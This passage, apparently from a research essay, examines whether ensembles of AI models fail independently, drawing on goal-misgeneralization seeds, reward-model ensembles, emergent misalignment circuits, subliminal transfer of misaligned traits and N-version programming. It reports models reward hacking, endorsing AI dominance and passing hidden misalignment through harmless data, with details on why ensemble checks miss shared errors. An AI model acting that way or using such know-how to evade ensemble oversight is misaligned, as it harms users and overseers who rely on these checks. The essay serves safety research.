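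The grammar result bears on Hubinger's claim that one kind of model usually outweighs the other by many bits. If 79 of 80 runs learned one rule and one learned the other, the estimated gap would be $\log_2 79$, or about 6.3 bits. A more even split would mean a smaller gap. So if training resembles random sampling, the gap in this case is only a few bits. However, the researchers chose this task because both rules fit the data and because earlier work had already found that runs split on it, so the result doesn't show how common such small gaps are.

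### Agents that run past the coin

The closest anyone has come to testing whether a goal recurs across seeds is a coin game in which the agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Langosco and colleagues, who ran it, report that this behaviour, like the wrong goals in their other games, was "consistent across multiple random seeds". They don't say how many seeds they used or give separate results for each.

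Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agent also went to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a method for preventing this, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The paper suggests that the difference may only mean that the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

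"Multiple" seeds means at least two, so together these papers describe at least four runs, and they report no exceptions. The table shows what you could infer from this and from larger experiments if every run had the goal. The last column assumes you thought every value of $p$ was equally likely before the experiment. Under that assumption, if all $n$ runs had the goal, the chance that five new members all have it is $(n+1)/(n+6)$.

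| Runs with the goal | Lower limit on $p$ (95% confidence) | Chance that five new members all have it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 80 of 80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Four runs are therefore compatible with a goal that appears in only half of training runs. I would be surprised if the true rate for the coin game were that low, since three groups saw the same result, but the published counts can't rule it out.

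Langosco and colleagues do give exact figures for some of their other tests, but these measure how consistent an agent is from one trial to the next. In one maze game, an agent that had learned to go to a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is good evidence that the agent goes by colour, but it doesn't show whether an agent trained with another seed would do the same.

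Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents all headed for a yellow line, but they differed in whether they preferred red or green. These results show that a training recipe can make one part of a goal almost certain and leave another part to chance.

Small changes to the training setup can also remove the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agents became much more likely to go for it. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. However often the goal recurred across seeds in the original game, that rate depended heavily on where the coin was placed in training, which was the same for every seed.

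Different proxies also appeared within a single run. Langosco and colleagues' agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor sent the agent straight through it in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. The two share most of their network and all of their experience, so in this case training them for different tasks was enough to produce different proxies.

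### Does the variation shrink as networks grow?

Hubinger argued that retrained networks already behave very similarly and would become more similar as they grew. Early measurements on image classifiers gave his argument some support. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) found that variance can fall as networks get wider, and *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that it typically rises and then falls. Both papers concern errors in classifying images, including corrupted images in the 2020 paper, so they don't establish whether larger networks would also become more alike in their goals.

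Newer results on language models are consistent with Hubinger's view about average predictions. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments, runs of the larger models became similar again faster late in training, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Larger models also acquire abilities more reliably. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, only some runs learned the repetition task at smaller sizes, but all ten did at larger sizes. In Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, but a model three times as large learned the format in essentially every run on the same mixture.

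On the grammar task, by contrast, the larger models differed from each other more than the smaller ones did. With three layers, nearly all the runs scored around 70%, because the models were too small to apply either rule consistently. With six layers, the models applied a rule consistently, but not all of them applied the same one. If models likewise need a certain capacity to pursue a goal consistently, then increasing their size could also make models trained the same way differ more, at least at first.

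Both patterns make sense if you score a run 1 when it has some property and 0 when it doesn't. The variance between runs is then

$$p(1-p),$$

which is zero when no run has the property, highest when half of them do, and zero again when they all do. The addition experiment went through much of this range. Models with one layer never managed the longer numbers, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, and their share then rose gradually as the models got deeper.

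When large models vary little in an ability across seeds, it usually means that every run has succeeded. Low variance in a hidden goal could mean either that none of the models have the goal or that all of them do, and knowing that variance falls with size isn't enough to tell which.

It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger models. The largest Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues retrained have 410 million parameters, very small by current standards, and the two unstable runs were both that size. They mention one set of much larger repeated runs, ten copies of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters each, but its makers haven't released the models. Zhao and colleagues cite the study of those copies as evidence that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can still vary between runs at larger sizes.

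### What this means for the recurrence rate

The runs in these experiments can perform nearly the same on average and still differ on a particular question, so it is a mistake to estimate $p$ for a hidden goal from how similar the models look on ordinary tests. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models differed by about one percentage point on the standard test, but you could not have inferred from that how many of them ignored word order.

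It may help to separate two things that a run needs before it can have a hidden goal. It has to learn the abilities that the goal requires, and it then has to acquire that goal instead of another:

$$p=P(\text{abilities})\times P(\text{goal}\mid\text{abilities}).$$

If a goal requires three abilities, and each independently appears in 80% of runs, the goal can appear in at most 51% of runs, because only that share has all three. This limit disappears for a larger model that always learns all three. Larger models tend to learn abilities more reliably, so an ensemble of them might have less of the variety that protects an ensemble of small models.

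The other factor is harder to estimate, and the results suggest that it varies widely between cases. It was probably high for running right in the coin game, and it was close to 0.5 for the choice between red and green. The strong form of low path dependence, in which every such rate is practically 0 or 1, therefore looks wrong for small models, but there is also little reason to assume that a new seed will usually produce a different goal.

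If each training run has an independent 50% chance of acquiring a hidden goal, most members will have the goal in half of all five-member ensembles, but all five will have it in only 3.1%. An ensemble therefore protects well against the goal only if any single member can block an action.

Close contests also take few runs to detect when you know what to test for. If $p$ is one half, ten runs will almost always include both kinds of model, since the chance that they all turn out the same is only 0.2%. But someone has to create the right test first, such as the sentence about the dog or the moved coin, because the ten runs would look the same on the training data and on any test that resembles it.

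## What happens when all members start from the same pretrained model?

Building an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times takes much less compute than pretraining each member separately. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT a hundred times and found that members made this way can still follow quite different rules. But a problem in the shared pretraining run can affect every member.

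Suppose one pretraining run in five produces a model whose fine-tunes acquire some hidden goal 90% of the time, and fine-tunes of the other models never acquire it. Any one member has an 18% chance of having the goal. If you pretrain five members separately, the chance that all five have it is $0.18^5$, or about 0.02%. If you pretrain once and fine-tune five times, the chance is $0.2\times0.9^5$, or about 12%, which is about 600 times higher.

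I made these numbers up, and nobody has measured the real ones for a hidden goal. The closest experiment separated the effects of the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed in reward models.

### Twenty-five reward models

A reward model scores answers roughly as a human rater would. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on pairs of answers, where a person has marked the better answer in each pair. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

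$$\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Developers then use the scores to improve another model, called the policy. If the reward model gives high scores to certain bad answers, the policy tends to learn to produce them, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different answers.

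Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with T5, a language model from Google. They pretrained it from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering questions as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for each task and size performed about equally well. For Reddit summaries, the largest models agreed with human raters 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

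The pretraining seed changed the starting weights and also which text the model learned from, since pretraining stopped before it had gone through the whole dataset once. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference between pretrained models came from the starting weights and how much from the text.

To see how the reward models behaved on less ordinary answers, the researchers had the policy write up to 64 summaries of a post and had one reward model pick the best. The largest reward models scored their own picks 2.88 on average. Other reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored those picks 2.63, and reward models with a different pretraining seed scored them 2.35. So about half of the drop from 2.88 to 2.35 appeared when only the fine-tuning seed changed, and the rest appeared only when the pretraining seed changed too. For the smallest models,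 nearly three-quarters of the drop appeared only when the pretraining seed changed.

Pairs of the largest reward models also picked the same summary out of 64 more often if they shared a pretrained model (43% of cases) than if they didn't (26%). Random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

The researchers then combined the reward models into ensembles of five. In some ensembles, the members had different pretraining seeds, while in others they shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Because the formula above depends only on differences between scores, each reward model could add its own constant to every score for a prompt, which would make a median or minimum across members meaningless. To prevent this, the researchers added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

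The ensemble averaged its members' scores to pick one Reddit summary from 64 candidates. The table shows how often that summary beat one from the unimproved policy.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million parameters | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

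At the largest size, an ensemble of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds cut the share of lost comparisons from 14.7% to 12.7%, and an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds cut it to 10%. But a single reward model of the next size up did about as well as the pretraining-seed ensemble, or better.

A still larger reward model judged these comparisons. It was trained on the same human preferences as the members, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2 as the judge, a language model that hadn't seen the preference data. On Reddit summaries, the ensembles with separately pretrained members again did better. On the assistant task, both kinds of ensemble beat single models when picking from 32 answers, but the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

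Reinforcement learning optimises the scores harder than picking from a list does, because the policy changes its answers over thousands of steps to score higher. A penalty normally keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour. Halving this penalty on the assistant task, with the smallest reward models, lowered the judge's score for a policy trained on a single reward model from 1.03 to −0.35. With an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04, and with five pretraining seeds it fell only from 1.75 to 1.22. All three policies were reward hacking, but the score fell least for the one trained on the most varied ensemble.

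### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

The researchers also found that, after reinforcement learning, the policies had writing habits that even separately pretrained ensembles hadn't prevented. Lists made up about 8% of both the assistant answers people preferred and those they rejected. After training with the ensemble, the policy gave lists about 50% of the time. The same happened to three of the policies trained on one member each.

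On Reddit posts, the policy trained with the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before, and the passages it copied from the post were also twice as long. People had preferred longer summaries only slightly, much less than this increase would suggest. On the news task, which scored summaries on sticking to the facts, the summaries became very short and left out numbers, so they were less likely to contain errors. This happened with every member of the ensemble.

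Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by how far the answers had moved from the training data. An ensemble's members tend to disagree near the boundary between answers they score well and answers they score badly. During training, a policy can move far from that boundary, to answers unlike any the raters saw, where all the reward models make the same mistake.

For example, suppose the raters only saw summaries of similar length and slightly preferred the longer ones. Five reward models might then add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra hundred characters. Their scores spread further apart as summaries get longer, but the average still rises by one point per hundred characters. A more cautious ensemble could subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average, and its score would still rise by 0.86 per hundred characters. The researchers tried a rule like this, and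 also tried taking the lowest of the five scores. Neither did consistently better than the plain average.

A scoring error in a reward ensemble becomes part of what a policy's training rewards, so five policies trained on the same ensemble would all learn from the same mistake, whatever their seeds. The error itself isn't a goal, because a reward model only rates answers, and a policy that writes lists may have picked up only a habit.

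Coste and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses "overoptimization" to mean reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work used synthetic preference labels, while they used labels from people and also looked for specific hacks. Both groups agree that ensembles help, and they differ mainly on how much of the problem remains. In 2022, Gleave and Irving had reported poor results with reward ensembles, and suspected the cause was that all the members came from one pretrained model. The experiment with 25 reward models suggests they were partly right, since separate pretraining helped but didn't stop the lists.

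### More judges and shared mistakes

Later work has made it clearer what an ensemble can do here. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use one. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\tilde r$ the reward model. The true reward that you lose by training a policy on $\tilde r$ instead of $r^*$ is at most

$$C_\lambda\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}\;\lVert r^*-\tilde r\rVert,$$

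where the last factor is the typical distance between the two rewards on answers from the base model, and $C_\lambda$ depends on the training settings. Averaging several reward models usually shortens this distance, but it leaves the part that comes from shared errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how a policy's search for high scores interacts with shared errors. Suppose that $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$. By the earlier formula for the variance of an average, they are worth only

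$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In one test with four real judges, $J_{\text{eff}}$ was about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. If you pick the best-scoring of $K$ answers, and errors are bell-shaped with variance $\sigma^2$ and mean zero, the ensemble overrates its choice on average by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{J_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and 64 answers, the limit is 2.9 for one judge and 1.4 for four independent judges. For four judges with a correlation of 0.56, it is 2.4, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not lower it below about 2.2.

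You provably can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, so you need an outside check on quality, such as a problem with a known answer.

They ran one test of that kind on school mathematics problems, with five judges and a very small model that wrote 32 answers to each problem. The model wrote at least one correct answer for about 37% of the test problems, but the averaged judges picked a correct answer for only 10%, about three percentage points better than single judges. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers.

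These judges came from three model families, so a shared pretrained model can't be the whole explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also mixed families, averaging the judgments of four models from different developers. The average gave a smoother reward than a single judge did, but the policy's performance collapsed late in training in both cases.

The choice of pretrained model can affect a reward model's scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with reward models built on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. In one pair, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the reward model built on Gemma gave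 its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual success, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original pretrained models, before any training on preferences. When they trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, the difference was "surprisingly durable". An ensemble of five Gemma fine-tunes would therefore probably share the bias towards words about relationships, so you couldn't detect it by looking for disagreement among the members.

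*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the model they were built on, even after accounting for the preference data. If a company builds its policy and all its reward models from one pretrained model, every reward model may slightly overrate the policy's answers.

### Harmful advice and the same attention heads

Emergent misalignment is closer to a hidden goal than a scoring error is. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Models fine-tuned in this way have endorsed AI dominance and extremist politics. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Emergent misalignment is useful for studying ensembles because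 you can fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on different datasets of this kind and see whether they become misaligned in the same way.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three fine-tunes of the same pretrained model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. They trained one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. On 168 questions about other subjects, between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned but coherent.

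They then looked for the attention heads responsible. For 50 questions, they took one acceptable answer and one harmful answer, ran each fine-tune on both, and averaged the difference in its internal activations. This gave a direction that roughly represents "harmful rather than acceptable". They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations in the harmful direction.

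Each fine-tune had 368 heads to test. Three heads, two in one layer and one a few layers earlier, were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. If you picked five heads at random from each model, all three picks would share a head less than once in a thousand tries.

Random picks are a weak comparison, though, because some heads may have a large effect on almost any change in behaviour, and all three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical fine-tune had written. A better test is whether the heads affect what the models say. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each fine-tune's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model, then had the fine-tune answer nine questions 16 times each. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads in the same layers.

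| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before. Doing the same to a model fine-tuned on good medical advice hardly changed its preference between acceptable and harmful answers.

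The researchers also swapped the three shared heads between fine-tunes. Replacing a fine-tune's heads with the original model's made harmful answers less likely. Using another fine-tune's heads instead restored 59% to 119% of the lost effect on average, depending on the pair. So the heads have much the same function in all three models, even though the models were fine-tuned on different data.

When researchers retrain a model from scratch, the attention head that does a given job can end up in a different layer. Here, the shared starting point seems to have kept the important heads in the same place. This helps an investigator, who can look in one member for a problem found in another, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping that members trained on different data will disagree.

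Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned only one model per dataset and used the same optimizer seed for all three. Their result shows what happens when the data change, so it doesn't give a recurrence rate across seeds. It also concerns how the models answer more than what goals they have. A language model rated the answers one at a time, and a model can give reckless advice on every subject without trying to achieve anything.

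### Does the outcome depend on the data or the starting model?

In all three of those datasets, people ask for advice and get bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this matters a great deal. They also extracted harmful directions from fine-tunes of one original model and compared them, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.77 between bad medical and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code.

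They then tested a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own harmful direction from its activations reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. So a repair that works on one member of an ensemble can make another worse, even if both started from the same model.

They could also predict which questions would get harmful answers. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. Closer questions got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

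Two ensemble members with the same starting model and the same data will probably misbehave on the same questions, because the distances are the same for both. Members fine-tuned on data in different formats might misbehave on different questions, so the others could outvote or block them. I don't know of anyone who has tested this with a vote.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used only the original model's activations on each question to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. The starting model therefore partly determines which questions draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning, though different datasets still produced different patterns.

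They also asked whether another way of training on the same data could avoid the problem. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In some runs the rate declined smoothly, in some it restarted partway through, and in others it rose and fell repeatedly. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both learned the financial advice better and behaved better on other questions. A large gap within such a pair would suggest that training could reach a different solution that fits the bad advice without broad misalignment.

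They found no clear case. The largest gap between any two runs was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions designed to test for harmful answers, and about 4 points on 200 everyday questions. It was 16 to 17 points on the 24 questions that earlier researchers had used, but the largest gap among many pairs will include some noise, and smaller question sets are noisier. The gaps on the other two sets also grew when they used smaller samples of those questions.

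In Hubinger's terms, this looks like low path dependence. Every schedule tested produced a broadly misaligned model, and the degree of misalignment mostly followed how well the model had learned the bad advice. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) suggesting that this may happen because training can find a generally harmful solution more easily than one that is harmful only about finance. But Zhang and colleagues tested schedules on just one model and one dataset, and runs can differ in more than their schedules. The result doesn't show that every fine-tuning seed would lead to the same behaviour, though it gives me little hope that a new seed alone would avoid the problem.

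### Traits that pass through harmless data

Members that start from the same model can also pick up traits from one another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model that loved owls write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned another model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. Misalignment passed from one model to another in the same way, through numbers, computer code or written-out reasoning.

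A short calculation shows why a shared starting point would make this possible. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

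$$\Delta^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\bigr)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had started from other weights, its outputs would also differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons, and the argument would fail. The calculation covers only one step and a small change, and it doesn't determine how much of a particular trait the student will acquire.

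Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how much misalignment a student model picks up from a misaligned teacher. They made the teacher by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers, then had it answer harmless questions and used an automatic filter to remove any answers that looked misaligned. They fine-tuned students, which started from the same original model, on the remaining answers. With Llama models of 8 billion parameters, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, the teachers 83.3% on average, and the students 57.6%.

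Students reached 71.5% when they learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In a third method, the students wrote all the answers themselves, and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token they had chosen. These students still reached 67.2%. In a further test of this method on a different model, removing the misaligned answers before each update did not change the result.

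The data affected how much misalignment passed from teacher to student. With mathematics problems instead of everyday questions, the students' misalignment was about 25% to 32%. In one test, the text was the correct solutions that came with the problems and the teacher supplied only its probabilities, but misalignment still rose to 21.8%.

The students also tended to give misaligned answers to the same kinds of question as their teacher, even when a different misaligned model had written the answers they trained on. In a test with a larger model, students of a teacher trained to be a bad medical tutor gave misaligned answers to more than 60% of medical tutoring questions. When the teacher had instead been trained to write bad sports summaries, its students gave misaligned answers to less than 10% of those questions, even if the bad medical tutor had written the text they trained on.

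In all these tests, students and teachers started from the same original model, so the results don't show how much would pass between models with different starting points.

An ensemble can still lose its variety after training has begun. Suppose a company fine-tunes five members from one pretrained model, using answers that an earlier fine-tune of that model wrote. If the earlier model had a hidden trait, all five could inherit it. Using new seeds or checking the answers for signs of the trait wouldn't prevent this. A company could also start with only one member that has the trait, then spread it to the other four by training the members on each other's answers.

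The process also works in reverse. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, the students went back to behaving almost like the original model. To correct its misaligned members this way, the company would still need to know which member was well behaved.

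## Do separately developed systems fail independently?

An ensemble of models from different companies doesn't depend on a single pretraining run. The models have different architectures, somewhat different data, and engineers who may never have met. If they failed independently, and each failed on one input in a thousand, two would fail together on only one in a million. From the late 1970s, some software engineers hoped that separately written versions of ordinary programs would fail independently, and researchers tested this in the 1980s.

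### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs and uses the majority result. Some systems instead use two versions and take a safe action when their outputs differ. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected if the outputs of its two programs kept differing, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red when the outputs differed.

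This only works if the versions rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote their own version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether an imaginary missile defence system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests.

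Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as you would expect if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from California failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, but it failed on all 323 inputs where a particular program from Virginia failed.

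About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This would work with exact arithmetic, but different small angles can have nearly identical cosines, which rounding can make equal. The students made the same mistakes without copying each other because these mistakes are easy to make.

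### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. They said that it measured the quality of casual classroom programming, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. They also pointed to a more disciplined experiment at UCLA, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

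Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had also done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests. The UCLA researchers hadn't reported any test of whether failures were independent, and counting identical faults can't show this, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

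The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are different from a software company. Knight and Leveson accepted that all the university experiments had these limits, but they saw no reason to think that professionals would make more varied mistakes. One of their own participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student with none. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which came to the same conclusion. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team.

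Using multiple versions greatly improved reliability in the experiment, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. With independent failures, the vote would have failed on about one. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

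### Why programmers who never meet fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a simple mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a given job and let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction that fail on input $x$, which measures how hard the input is. A randomly chosen program run on a random input $X$ fails with probability $E[\theta(X)]$.

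Now pick two programs independently. On a particular input $x$, they both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so for that input their failures really are independent. But you don't know which input will come up, so you have to average over all of them:

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta(X)^2]=E[\theta(X)]^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The first term on the right is what you'd get from independent failures. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their authors had no contact.

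Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. One program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but the real figure is $0.02\times0.5^2$, or 0.5%, fifty times higher. If one program fails, the input must be in the hard 2%, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

You can do the same calculation with Knight and Leveson's counts. An average program failed on 0.07% of random inputs. On an input where one program had failed, another failed about 1.8% of the time. That is about 26 times the average rate, but still low enough for voting to be worthwhile.

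In the example with 2% hard inputs, voting would not reduce failures. Each program is as likely to be wrong as right on a hard input, so if there are only two possible answers, a majority is wrong half the time, whether you have 3 programs or 301. If $\theta$ were 0.6 on those inputs, voting would increase failures. One program would fail on 1.2% of inputs, a vote of three would fail on 1.3%, and a vote of a very large number would fail on nearly 2%. A consensus rule does better. With $\theta$ at 0.5, five programs all give the wrong answer on only 0.06% of inputs, which is still millions of times more often than if they failed independently.

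This is the same algebra that made an uncertain recurrence rate so harmful, with hard and easy inputs replacing bad and good training recipes.

Measuring how often the versions fail together would avoid assuming that they fail independently, but it isn't practical for very rare failures. American regulators usually interpret their rule for critical aircraft systems as allowing at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Running one system for that long would take more than 100,000 years. Testing each version separately and multiplying the failure rates assumes the independence you needed to prove. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption for systems that must be this reliable.

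### Using two methods instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that people write by different methods, perhaps in different languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has its own hard inputs. If method A fails on input $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)$ and method B with probability $\theta_B(x)$, then

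$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two programs will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method fails only on its own 2% of inputs, and on those it fails half the time. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If they overlap completely, the programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs, as before. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together on 0.25%, which is still 25 times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent. The joint failure rate would fall to 0.01% only if the overlap were 2% of the hard inputs. So using a second method can easily reduce joint failures, but reducing them to the independent rate requires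 methods with almost entirely different weaknesses.

Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment rather contrived, and they doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

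Using different methods can also make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose three groups of difficult inputs each make up 1% of the total. Method A always fails on groups 1 and 2, method B on groups 2 and 3, and method C on groups 1 and 3. Three programs written by method A would all fail on the same 2% of inputs. With one program from each method, two of the three are wrong on every difficult input, so if those two give the same wrong answer, the vote fails on 3%. But the three are never all wrong at once, so requiring all three to agree would catch every failure.

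The main objection to N-version programming was always the cost of writing the same program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one language model writes every version, whatever is hard for that model will be hard in all of them.

### Which changes make neural networks fail differently?

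The two formulas also apply to ensembles of neural networks. Let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of training runs whose networks get $x$ wrong. Retraining with a new seed is like taking another program from the same pool, so the variance formula applies. Changing the training recipe is like changing the method, so the covariance formula applies.

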